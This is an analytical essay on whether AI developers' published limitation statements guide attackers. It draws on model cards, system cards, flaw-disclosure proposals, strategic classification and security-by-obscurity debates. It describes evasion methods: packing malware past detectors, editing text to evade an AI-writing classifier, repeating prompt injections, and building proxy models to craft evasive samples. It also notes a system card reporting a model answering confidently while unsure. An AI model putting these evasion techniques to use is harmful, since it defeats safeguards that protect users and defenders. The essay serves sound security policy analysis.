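# Published limitations of AI systems as a guide for attackers

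## What limitation statements say and how an attacker can use them

Companies that develop AI systems usually publish limitation statements, which describe the conditions in which they know their systems fail or perform poorly. Customers need these statements to decide whether and how to use a product, but attackers can read them too. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), a proposal for handling reports of faults in AI models, gives a sample line for a program that classifies files as malicious or harmless: "Binary packing is a known vulnerability of this malware detection model". According to the rest of the line, the vendor has no plans to build mitigations.

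Packing a binary means compressing or encrypting a program file and attaching a small routine that restores the original when the file runs, so the program behaves exactly as before. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) lists legitimate reasons for packing, such as speeding up downloads and protecting intellectual property. Packing also hinders detectors that examine a file without running it, because they cannot read the machine instructions until something unpacks them.

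A buyer who reads the sample line learns not to rely on the detector alone for packed files. The buyer can unpack them first, or run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a suspect program can do no damage, and watch what they do. An attacker who reads the same line learns to pack the malware, and also learns roughly how long the trick will work, because Cattell and colleagues reserve this part of the documentation for problems that the vendor will not or cannot fix within the next year.

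The same condition can lead to both accidental and induced failures. An accidental failure is a wrong or harmful output that arises in ordinary use, without anyone trying to cause it. For example, a software firm might pack its installer to shorten the download, and the detector flags it as malware. If a criminal packs a malicious program so that the detector lets it through, the failure is induced, because someone deliberately created the conditions in which the system fails. A warning about accidental failures can therefore help someone induce failures, so developers have to decide how much to publish, and to whom.

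Few authors have examined this conflict directly. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, argues for more security information in AI documentation but concedes that attackers might use it to build targeted attacks. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) also warns that too much disclosure may give attackers a roadmap. Neither paper measures how often attackers use documentation this way.

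### Where developers state limitations

A model card is a standard document that describes a model's intended uses, excluded uses, test results and limitations. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and wanted it to fill one or two pages. An excluded use, which they call an out-of-scope use, is an application area, user group, language or setting for which the developer does not intend the system. They put these exclusions under "Intended Use" and modeled them on warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

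Limitations also appear elsewhere in the card. One part covers the groups, instruments and surroundings that can change performance. For example, face detectors often do worse in dim light. Another part breaks down error rates by those factors, and a last part lists caveats. In the template from *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), this last part includes gaps in the test data, such as missing demographic groups. Google's guide *Explore a model card* puts usage and limitations under one heading, which can include the conditions a user must meet for the model to work well.

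A model card's caveats can leave out failures that its results show. Mitchell and colleagues drew up an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its results show that "smiling" verdicts were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, but the caveats do not mention older men. An attacker, or a careful customer, has to find this failure in the charts.

A system card is a longer report on a whole AI product, including its safeguards and safety tests. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies often use the two names for the same kind of document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, with limitations scattered among the findings. Anthropic found surprisingly many cases where the model stated an answer confidently while unsure of it. It also found that the model invented facts slightly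 more often than its predecessor, despite being more accurate overall. Anthropic mentions in one short sentence that output quality varies by language, and refers readers to a separate Usage Policy for prohibited uses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes the limits of its tests. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded that description, cautioning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

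Instructions for use resemble a product manual. The provider, the company that develops an AI system, supplies them to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. They state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that can lower that accuracy. European Union law will require them for high-risk systems. A provider can restrict the instructions to its customers, but it usually publishes model cards and system cards.

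### What an excluded use gives away

When a limitation statement excludes a use, the training data or tests for that use were often thin. Mitchell and colleagues say their smile detector is unsuitable for detecting emotion because the people who labelled the photographs judged physical appearance, not feeling. If an employer used the detector anyway to rate job applicants' enthusiasm, it would measure only whether they smiled, and an applicant who had read the model card would know to hold a smile.

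The second example card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a classifier that scores comments for toxicity, and it rules out using the classifier for fully automated moderation. According to the card's caveats, the developers generated the test comments from templates, and these covered only a small set of very specific cases. Somebody who wants to post abuse can infer that the developers know less about how the classifier handles phrasing unlike the templates. This suggests where to look, but the attacker still has to find a phrase that gets through.

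Other exclusions have little to do with performance. A licence may forbid weapons work or political campaigning for legal reasons, even where the model would do the job well, so an attacker learns nothing from the ban about where the model errs. Readers can tell the two kinds of exclusion apart more easily when a developer keeps its prohibitions in a separate policy, as Anthropic does. If one list mixes legal and technical exclusions, readers have to guess from the wording.

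Even an informative exclusion helps an attacker only if some deployer has ignored it. An applicant can exploit the smile detector's weakness only if an employer uses it to judge emotion. Packing is a harder problem for defenders because any malware detector will encounter packed files in its ordinary work, so a buyer cannot avoid them by keeping to the intended use.

### What does not count as induced failure

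When someone asks a chatbot for malicious code and gets code that works, the system has done its task correctly, and the harm comes from what the person does with the code. A statement about where the model performs badly does not help that person.

Jailbreaks blur this distinction. OpenAI defines them as adversarial prompts designed to elicit harmful help by getting around a model's training to refuse. Suppose a developer had published that its model is less likely to refuse harmful requests in a particular language. A harmful request in that language would exploit a stated limitation, but the model's failure to refuse would also count as induced.

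Prompt injection is a clearer case. The attacker places instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, so that the system follows them instead of the user's instructions.

Induced failure also differs from an outsider's discovery and reporting of a new flaw, which raises the question of how long the outsider should stay silent while the developer makes repairs. A limitation statement comes from the developer and describes something the developer already knows about and has sometimes decided not to repair. *Building Trust* (2024) recommends such statements partly so that outsiders can check, before reporting a problem, what the producer has already said it will not address. Its example is a language model with no protections, for which prompt injections are out of scope. Similarly, under the proposal by Cattell and colleagues, a vendor could reject a report that packed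 malware evades its detector, because the documentation already excludes packing.

### From the statement to the damage

To exploit a published limitation, an attacker has to identify the failure condition from the statement, create that condition, get the wrong output and use it to cause damage. The attempt can fail at any of these steps.

A public document is easy to read, but the attacker must also know that the target runs the system it describes, and which version. Mitchell and colleagues compare the first and fifth versions of the toxicity classifier. The first performed poorly on several identity terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth treated them more equitably. An attacker who relied on the card for the first version would plan badly against the fifth. Cattell and colleagues point out that when a vendor hosts a model on its own computers, users often cannot see which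 version they are using.

An attacker needs a specific statement to identify a failure condition. Anthropic says that quality varies by language but does not name the weak languages. Success rates also leave out the failure conditions. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23 percent. About one attempt in 480 therefore worked, but the rate does not show which ones. The statement about packing is specific enough because the failure condition has the same name as a well-known technique.

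An attacker needs access to the system's inputs to create the condition. Appel describes attackers by their knowledge, capabilities and goals. The limitation statement gives the attacker knowledge, while capability here means the data and features that the attacker can alter. Packing a file is easy. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* used UPX, a popular packing program, to pack the malicious and harmless files in its test set. Anyone can shorten or translate a text. But an attacker who has read that a face detector does poorly in dim light has to change the lighting, and may decide it isn't worth the trouble. Appel stresses that attackers weigh what an attack requires against what they gain from it, so a condition that is hard to create gives the system some protection even when the limitation is public.

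Packing is less certain to cause a wrong output than the sample line suggests. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) cites a large study in which machine-learning models could still tell malicious from harmless files after packing, as long as the packers were not too novel and the training data represented them properly. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) examined real malware from a commercial feed. The share of packed samples ranged from none to 99 percent across malware families, but packing was less closely associated with misclassification than one might expect. An attacker may therefore gain nothing from a common packer and would do better with a rare one.

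To be useful to an attacker, the error must also favor the attacker. Most of the packed files in the training data of *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* were malicious, so a detector could learn to treat packing as a sign of malware, and the study set out to test for that shortcut. Such a detector would flag an attacker's packed malware, and it would also wrongly flag packed software from honest firms.

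Attackers can make up for an unreliable attack by repeating it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily try thousands of targets.

A wrong output does damage only if a person or system acts on it. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of an altered stop sign that a car's software reads as a speed limit. It argues that safety-critical systems need fail-safe mechanisms, which shut the system down or return it to a safe state when an error occurs. In the malware case, the file still has to run on a victim's machine, and a sandbox may expose it first. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification*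 notes that packing was one of the main reasons researchers introduced sandboxes. A buyer who has acted on the sample line can therefore stop an attacker who has read it.

### OpenAI's text classifier of 2023

On January 31, 2023, OpenAI released a free tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Fortune (2023) presented it as a way to help teachers who suspected students of handing in ChatGPT's work, and quoted Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, saying the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes".

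OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gave two figures from a test on a deliberately difficult set of English texts. The classifier correctly labelled 26 percent of the AI-written texts as likely AI-written, and it wrongly put the same label on 9 percent of the human-written ones. Below the figures stood six limitations:

- The classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and sometimes wrong on longer ones.
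- It sometimes labelled human writing as AI-written with high confidence.
- It did much worse in languages other than English and was unreliable on computer code.
- It could not judge highly predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers.
- People could edit AI-written text to evade it.
- On texts very unlike its training data it was sometimes extremely confident and wrong.

A student who wanted to cheat could use several of these entries as instructions, by keeping the answer short or rewording it. The entry about mislabelled human writing would not help a student cheat, but it was the one teachers most needed, because a teacher who trusted the label could accuse an innocent student.

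The list probably gave a cheat little extra help. In OpenAI's test, 74 percent of the AI-written texts did not receive the label even with no attempt at evasion, so a student who had never seen the page already had good odds of avoiding detection. OpenAI withdrew the tool by July 20, 2023, citing its low accuracy and not mentioning attacks. An attacker could have followed the limitation statement step by step, but the case offers no evidence that anyone did. Vendors of newer detectors publish similar cautions. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, has advised teachers not to act against a student on the basis of its AI score alone.

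## The case for stating limitations in full

The simplest policy is to publish every known limitation. Its supporters know that attackers will read the statements too, but they argue that a system is already unsafe if it depends on nobody finding out how it fails, and that silence leaves users unable to protect themselves. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) develop this argument at length in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* and ask what AI developers can learn from computer security, where researchers and companies have argued about secrecy for decades.

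### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher's design must not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key has to stay secret, and a key is a short piece of information, such as a number, that sender and receiver share and can easily change. If the enemy captures the key, the sender and receiver choose another. If their security depended on a secret design and the enemy learned it, they would have to invent a new cipher and teach it to everyone who used the old one. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later made the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system being used."

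Security by obscurity means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works as its main protection. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding the design of a well-protected system can slow attackers down, because they first have to work out how it operates. They object to treating that delay as the main defence, since owners who do so can feel safe when they are not. Secrecy also tends to weaken systems over time, because outsiders cannot look for faults and other designers cannot learn from them. But Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who has noted that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

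They also distinguish a flaw from the attacks that exploit it. The flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and an attacker may find it independently. A criminal who has a malware detector can pack a file and see whether the detector lets it through. An honest buyer has less reason to run that test, so the vendor's silence may hide the weakness from the buyer but not from the criminal.

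### Negative guarantees

Security engineers usually write a threat model for what they build. In it, they state what the system guarantees, against which threats and under what conditions, and what it does not protect against. Hall and colleagues call this last part "negative guarantees". They think AI researchers have made more progress on positive guarantees, such as formal definitions of fairness and robustness.

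A list of exclusions would be a start, but they want something more complete. Anyone who thinks of a new threat should be able to tell from a short section of the specification whether the system covers it. The line about binary packing names one technique. A negative guarantee for the same detector might read, "This product gives no assurance about any file whose instructions it cannot read without running the file." That sentence would apply to packing and also to concealment methods that nobody has invented yet.

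Stated limitations help users decide where not to rely on a tool and plan for its failure elsewhere. They also let researchers test the assumptions behind a system and trace the consequences when an assumption proves false. Hall and colleagues give an example from cryptography. When researchers broke the SIDH scheme, they could note immediately that their attack also defeated SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

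Hall and colleagues accept that a complete account is a distant goal. This is especially so for language models, because developers find many failures by sampling outputs, which can miss others. For now, a developer could more realistically state which conditions it has tested and guarantee nothing outside them. Because the model may work well in most untested conditions, such a broad statement gives attackers little direction, but it also gives users little help.

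The history of anonymised data suggests that specific warnings change behaviour more than general ones. Companies and governments used to publish personal records after removing names, and some treated these records as safe to use for any purpose. Critics had doubts early on, but according to Hall and colleagues, practice changed only after researchers identified individuals in published data from sources such as AOL and Netflix. Organisations then became more cautious, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for measuring some of the risks of identification. However, this problem was easy to fix because an organisation could simply stop releasing the data.

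### Listing flaws that nobody will repair

Cattell and colleagues turn the general argument into a procedure called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They adapt it from coordinated vulnerability disclosure in software, where the person who finds a fault reports it privately to the vendor and publishes it after a delay, which gives the vendor time to repair it. Hall and colleagues also support this delay, so their case for openness does not require publishing every detail immediately. If no repair is coming, however, waiting for one would keep the fault secret for the life of the product.

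Software engineers can often recognize a vulnerability without knowing much about what the program is for. AI models are harder to judge because people expect them to make some mistakes. A spam filter that misses one unwanted email is working normally, but an easy way to get any email past it deserves a report. Cattell and colleagues therefore define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's stated intent and scope. Under this definition, nobody can identify a flaw without good documentation of that intent and scope.

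The intent statement describes the system's purpose and gives measures of how well it should perform. For a malware detector, it might specify that the system sorts Windows program files into malicious and harmless ones and counts adware as malicious. It might also include a promise that, for each customer with more than 100 machines, the detector will have a false positive rate of 0.001 (wrongly flagging about one harmless file in 1,000) and a false negative rate of 0.1 (missing about one malicious file in ten).

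The scope statement lists what the system is not designed to do and its known flaws, including some the vendor can never fix. Besides the line about packing, Cattell and colleagues give an example for an image model. It warns that small, deliberate changes to a picture can fool the model and tells readers not to use it for sensitive applications.

If the vendor publishes this list and a researcher later reports a failure that is not on it, the vendor cannot easily claim that it had always considered the failure acceptable. Users also need this information so they can change what they do. Cattell and colleagues describe a model that passes an independent audit for bias but later proves biased against a group the auditor did not examine. Members of that group, and everyone who uses the model, can adapt only if they know about the bias.

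A vendor could abuse the arrangement by listing every awkward defect and then rejecting reports about them. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause. Once enough customers use a general-purpose model for a task, researchers can report flaws in how it performs that task, even if the vendor never intended that use. Researchers can also appeal to an independent panel. The vendor must also show its list to potential buyers, who may choose another product if the list contains too many defects.

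### The price of opacity

Secrecy can also hurt the institution that practises it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a mathematical model of a bank that approves or denies loans. Applicants want approval whether or not they would repay, and they can change some of the information the bank looks at, for instance by opening more credit cards. Each change has a cost, so applicants make the cheapest one that will win approval, provided the loan is worth that cost to them.

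The bank expects this and chooses a rule that should work well after applicants have adjusted to it. If it publishes the rule, they respond to the rule itself. If it hides the rule, they estimate it from the decisions that other people received, and respond to their estimate. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the difference between the bank's error rates in these two situations:

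price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the bank's rule and f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it. The first term is the share of applicants the bank misjudges when they respond to the estimate, and the second is the share it misjudges when they know the rule. A positive price means that hiding the rule makes the bank's decisions less accurate.

A made-up credit score shows how a small misunderstanding can cause many errors. Suppose everyone with a score of 600 or more will repay, and any applicant can add up to 50 points by gaming the score. The bank sets its threshold at 650. If the threshold is public, everyone who starts at 600 or above can reach it and nobody below 600 can, so the bank makes no mistakes. Now suppose the bank hides the threshold and applicants guess that it is 640. Those between 600 and 639 raise their scores only to 640, and those between 640 and 649 do nothing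 because they think they already qualify. The bank rejects both groups, although all of them would have repaid.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule must increase the bank's errors if the share of applicants whose outcome changes is more than twice the bank's error rate under the public rule. Suppose the bank misjudges 4 of 100 applicants when the rule is public, and hiding the rule changes 10 decisions. Each change either corrects a mistake or creates one. The bank had made only 4 mistakes, so at most 4 of the changes can be corrections. At least 6 must be new mistakes, which raises the total from 4 to at least 6.

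When hiding the rule changes fewer decisions, it can either increase or reduce the bank's errors. Ghalme and colleagues constructed one population in which secrecy consistently reduced them. They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. In that simulation, hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. The simulation counted a decision as correct if it matched Prosper's own risk grade, so it did not test whether borrowers repaid.

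Repeated decisions can produce the same problem. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider people who know only earlier rules, such as students who have seen last year's admission cutoffs, and who respond to an average of those rules that gives recent ones more weight. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how slowly these people forget. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or by 10 when γ is 0.9.

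Full publication does not always lead to the most accurate decisions. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes cases in which a decision-maker does best by revealing true but incomplete information. This can help qualified people pass without giving unqualified people enough information to do the same.

All three papers model people adapting to a rule to get a favorable decision. They do not model sabotage, which limits what they show about limitation statements. In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, secrecy changes outcomes only from approval to denial. This hurts the bank when the people it denies would have repaid. If they were all attackers, the bank would be right to deny them and would gain from secrecy.

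The result therefore supports publishing a limitation only where honest people also need to adapt to it. For example, a software firm whose packed installer sets off a malware detector can release an unpacked version if it knows what caused the alarm.

### Security as an excuse

A developer that decides for itself which limitations are too dangerous to publish can also hide defects that are merely embarrassing. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an omission was made for safety or to avoid embarrassment, because they would see the same gap in the document and hear the same explanation.

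OpenAI's published limitations for its text classifier included one about editing, which could help cheats, and one about mislabelled human writing, which only reflected badly on the product. A developer with a general right to withhold limitations for security reasons could have left out both.

Hall and colleagues explain why companies might be tempted to disclose less. Most customers cannot evaluate an AI system, and the harm from a failure is often hard to see, so customers put little pressure on companies to be open. This creates a moral hazard, in which a company takes less care because other people bear much of the harm. *Building Trust* adds that many AI companies put speed to market ahead of thorough safety testing, and that voluntary self-regulation has not been enough. Hall and colleagues also report that some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings.

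In addition to citing security, companies have long argued that openness about their technology would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation. Hall and colleagues reply that computer security became more open despite these objections, and that the industry does not appear to have suffered badly.

A vendor can also conceal a defect by repairing it. Cattell and colleagues note that vendors sometimes, though not often, reject a report and then quietly fix the problem. If the vendor hosts the model on its own computers, outsiders cannot reproduce the failure after the fix. Cattell and colleagues conclude that the vendor should not be the only judge of whether a flaw exists, especially when nobody else can check.

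These incentives are a good reason to distrust a developer's private decision to withhold something, but they do not prove that everything must be public. The panel that Cattell and colleagues propose could examine a vendor's confidential evidence without releasing it, and could presumably also check whether a security claim was genuine. Full publication has the practical advantage of not needing such a panel.

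### When publication makes a system less useful

Hall and colleagues identify an important exception to their own argument. Developers often build AI systems to score well on a metric, a number that stands in for what they want. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, if students learn that a grading program rewards long essays, they will write longer ones, and length will no longer indicate quality.

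Publishing a metric can therefore make a system worse at its job. Hall and colleagues know of no "good analogue" for this in security research. They still see important benefits in publishing metrics, partly because people checking a system for bias need to know what it optimises, but they do not resolve the conflict.

The exception seems to apply to failure conditions as well, because these are often the cases where the metric no longer matches the developer's real aim. Knowing how a toxicity classifier calculates its score would help someone get abuse past it, but a list of abusive phrasings that it scores as harmless would help them more.

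The work on the price of opacity is only a partial answer. The bank can publish its rule because it has already raised the threshold to allow for gaming, whereas the vendor in the sample line about packing has made no such allowance.

### Is a failure condition more like a design or a key?

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's designer can safely publish the design as long as the key stays secret. A list of failure conditions has something in common with both the design and the key.

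Like the design of a cipher, a failure condition is the same for every customer and hard to change. All copies of a malware detector share a weakness, and removing it may require retraining the model or changing its architecture. Anyone who can test the detector may find the weakness. Kerckhoffs advised against relying on secrets of this kind. Honest users also have a reason to know about a failure condition, but they do not need another person's key to use a cipher safely.

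Publishing a failure condition, though, can do more harm than publishing a cipher's design. An attacker who knows the design of a good cipher still cannot read the messages, but one who knows that a detector misses packed files may need only a packing program to evade it. The failure condition can then work like a stolen key, and the harm can last longer. The key's owner can replace it the same day, but the detector's vendor may need years to remove the weakness, if it can do so at all. Because AI failures are so hard to repair, some writers prefer to compare AI with biosecurity.

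Kerckhoffs's principle is a requirement for designers, and a detector that works only while attackers don't know its weakness does not meet it. Publishing the weakness does not make the detector stronger. Cryptographers can replace a broken cipher with a better one, but buyers of AI systems have less choice because every model makes mistakes.

A whole product may still meet the requirement even if the model inside it falls short. Cattell and colleagues describe a language model whose card lists hate speech as a possible output. The card for the complete system describes a second model that detects and blocks the hate speech. An attacker who reads both cards still has to get past the second model. Full publication is easiest to defend in cases like this, where another safeguard stands between the model's failure and any damage, as a sandbox does for packed files.

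## The case for withholding detail

A developer can warn users that a system has limits without describing the conditions that make it fail. The vendor of the malware detector, for example, could write, "This detector may miss some malicious files and should not be your only protection," without mentioning packing. A buyer would still know to keep a second safeguard, but an attacker would have to work out which files get through.

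A detailed warning about a failure in an AI system protects only the honest users who read it and act on it, but a single attacker who reads it may be able to harm many people. If the developer has no plans to repair the failure, the warning stays useful to attackers for as long as the product is in service. The argument for withholding detail does not assume that secrecy will stop a skilled attacker forever.

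Hardly anyone has argued specifically for withholding detail from limitation statements. The closest arguments come from writers who want more documentation but worry about who will read it, and from a debate over whether to publish AI research that criminals could misuse.

### Doubts among supporters of documentation

Appel proposes adding a security section to the model card. In it, the developer would describe how sensitive the model's data are, how many people have access to the model and what an attacker might gain. The developer would also list the defences it has applied, state how many queries a user may send in a given period, and report the results of security tests. Several of these entries could help an attacker, who could choose an attack that the listed defences don't address and keep the number of queries within the stated limit.

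Appel lists this danger as a challenge for the proposal, particularly for public and open-source models, but does not suggest a way around it. The paper proposes an experiment in which testers attack systems that have the new documentation and systems that don't, and compare the success rates. Appel wants to find out whether writing the section makes developers more careful. The same experiment could measure the danger if some of the testers read the documentation first.

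*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 open problems in preventing people from using AI to generate child sexual abuse material. Problem B4 is how model cards can "encourage transparency without inadvertently enabling offenders". A card that describes a model's child-safety measures helps a careful company choose a well-protected model, but it can also help an offender find a weakly protected one. Leaving out technical detail does little to prevent this, because an offender choosing between models may only need to know whether a safeguard exists.

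Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Five had no card, and of the other nine, only OpenAI's two Sora models had cards with sections on child safety and this kind of material. Kale and colleagues caution that a gap in the documentation does not prove that a safeguard is missing. Neither an offender nor a careful company therefore learns much from the gap.

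Despite the danger, they want lawmakers to make developers disclose whether they filtered abuse material out of their training data. They also value model cards because filling one in gives developers an occasion to assess their safeguards. A developer could get that benefit without publishing the card.

### Who gains from publication

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. Critics who wanted full publication also drew on software security, arguing that criminals could build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that obscurity was no protection.

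Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against assuming that lessons from software security apply to AI. They set out the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. They discuss research that people could misuse rather than developers' accounts of where their systems fail, but most of the factors apply to such accounts too.

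Shevlane and Dafoe call the first factor counterfactual possession, meaning that attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it themselves or hear it from other attackers. A criminal who already tests packed files against the detector learns nothing from the vendor's statement about packing. Researchers sometimes add that someone else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe think this should not count. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to adopt.

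The second factor is whether attackers can absorb and apply the knowledge. This depends on whether they will notice and understand the document, whether they must add skill and money of their own, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. The line about packing is easy to exploit in all these respects, since a criminal can use a description of what the detector cannot read to decide what to send it.

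Publishing a weakness helps attackers of middling ability most, because the most skilled could have found it themselves and the least skilled cannot use it even after reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them a "Goldilocks zone". It widens when the knowledge takes little skill to apply. If a system fails on short texts, for instance, almost anyone who reads about the failure can cause it.

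Both factors apply to defenders as well. A warning is worth more to them when a system has many hidden weaknesses than when it has a single obvious one that they already know about. The remaining factors concern the remedy:

- **Effort:** how many more people will look for a solution after publication.
- **Availability:** whether an effective solution exists. A superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may lie in the fundamentals of the system. Sometimes it is enough to detect the attack, but some attacks are too powerful for any defence.
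- **Spread:** how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it. A company can fix its website in one place, but new locks require work on every door.

When the possible harm is larger, the consequences of publishing are larger too, whether they are good or bad.

By this account, the line about packing is a poor candidate for publication because attackers can apply it easily and the vendor has no repair planned. The case for publishing it is that attackers could find the weakness by testing, and buyers can protect themselves with a sandbox. The framework does not assign weights to these considerations. It also covers only security and leaves out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public oversight, so even a clear result against publication would not settle whether to publish.

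### Why AI may differ from software

Under the framework, disclosing software flaws tends to help defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that defenders have the same advantages with AI, mainly because AI can imitate people and so exploit their social habits.

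In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people identify one another by voice, and nobody can patch that habit like a software flaw. Researchers could warn people to be less trusting of what they hear, but people might then doubt true information too.

Detectors of AI-generated material might help, but attackers can train their own systems to evade them. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, ran its articles through a detector and discarded those the detector recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was also trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. A published list of the articles a detector misses would help an attacker even more, because the attacker would not have to run the filter.

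Another argument for withholding detail depends on who would discover an insight without the publication. In some cases the defenders are large technology companies that employ many AI researchers, so they may learn less from publication than attackers do. This argument has probably weakened the most since 2020, because many more people now have access to capable models.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software security. Their main reason applies only partly to limitation statements, because the voice fraud exploited people's habits, whereas an induced failure exploits the AI system itself, which its developer can sometimes change. In an appendix on accidental harm, they note that when the technology itself is deficient, researchers can delay publication until they have fixed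 it. That would justify withholding details of a fixable failure until it is fixed, but many AI failures are hard to fix.

### Viruses and master keys

Biologists who study dangerous viruses are often more guarded about their results than people who look for software flaws, and Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests why. A paper on how to make a new virus might help other scientists prepare a vaccine, but some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine. In such cases publication is much less useful to defenders but still as useful to attackers. If scientists could develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time, publication could still do more good than harm.

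Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear engineering. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made it easier for countries to destroy each other's cities, but it would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

When nobody can repair an AI failure, publishing it will not lead to a fix, but it lets buyers stop using the system where it fails. Such a failure is only partly comparable to a virus without a vaccine, because a hospital cannot opt out of an epidemic.

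A closer comparison is a method, published by a researcher in 2003, for working out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple or completely effective countermeasure except to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people were used to publishing flaws. A building's owner could respond by paying for new locks, but a hotel guest who might lose a suitcase probably never heard about the flaw and could not have changed the locks anyway. Limitation statements for AI systems can create the same divide, because the deployer decides whether to keep the system while its customers may suffer from the errors.

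### Attention hazard

Public information can do little harm when hardly anyone has noticed it. In his 2011 paper "Information Hazards", the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "attention hazard" for the risk of drawing attention to an especially powerful idea or fact, even one that people already know. Attackers have many methods to choose from, most of which will not work, so a hint about which one to pursue is valuable to them.

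The smile detector's high error rate for older men, which appears only in the charts of its model card, is a limitation of this kind. Stating it in the caveats would not publish any new fact, but more people would notice it, and some of them might exploit it. The same would happen if someone collected the limitations scattered through Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 on a single page.

Shevlane and Dafoe allow for this when they ask how attentive attackers are and how a publication presents its contents. The developer's choice of which failures to list also informs attackers. Developers have usually tested their systems more thoroughly than outsiders have, so an attacker can assume that a listed failure is real and worth trying.

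Burying the information is a poor remedy, however. It deters casual attackers, but an attacker with one valuable target has good reason to read 190 pages. A customer comparing ten products does not, and may miss a problem they need to know about. Bostrom also noted that an attempt at concealment can attract attention. Attackers who see a blacked-out paragraph under "Limitations" learn that there is something to look for.

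### What MITRE advises organisations to keep quiet

Security professionals already treat technical publications as a source of information for attackers. The American non-profit MITRE still updates *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One entry under "Reconnaissance", the stage at which attackers gather information, describes how they search research papers and company blogs to learn how and where an organisation uses AI. They can then choose a target, adapt an existing attack to it, or build a substitute, or proxy, model to practise on. Another entry describes how attackers who have chosen a target search for its known weaknesses, using research on that class of model and ready-made programs that carry out the attack.

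Palo Alto Networks, a security company, tested a similar attack on its own product, which detects the network traffic of malware. Its researchers used a public paper to build a model that performed about as well as the real one. They then made malicious samples and adjusted them until they evaded detection. The paper described a detection method, not a system's limitations, but the test shows how technical documentation can save an attacker work.

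As a countermeasure, MITRE advises organisations to limit what they publish about the AI in their products and services, including researchers' names and department structures. Outsiders could use these details to infer which techniques the organisation uses. MITRE also recommends limiting the release of data, algorithms, model designs and saved copies of models that are in use or closely resemble those in use.

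Neither entry mentions model cards or limitation statements. Both mainly protect information about what a system consists of and who uses it, which suggests another way to withhold detail. A bank could decline to disclose which fraud detector it uses, so attackers would not know which vendor's published limitations apply to it. Other buyers could still read those limitations in full, but the bank's customers would not know which system was judging them.

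ATLAS also contains evidence that secrecy may not last. Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, researchers at Brown University rebuilt it from information OpenAI had published and open-source materials. Shevlane and Dafoe identify them as two master's students who wanted to show that partial publication was futile. Outsiders can also find weaknesses, as researchers did when they discovered a string of characters that hid malicious files from a commercial malware detector.

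### The Marines and the cardboard box

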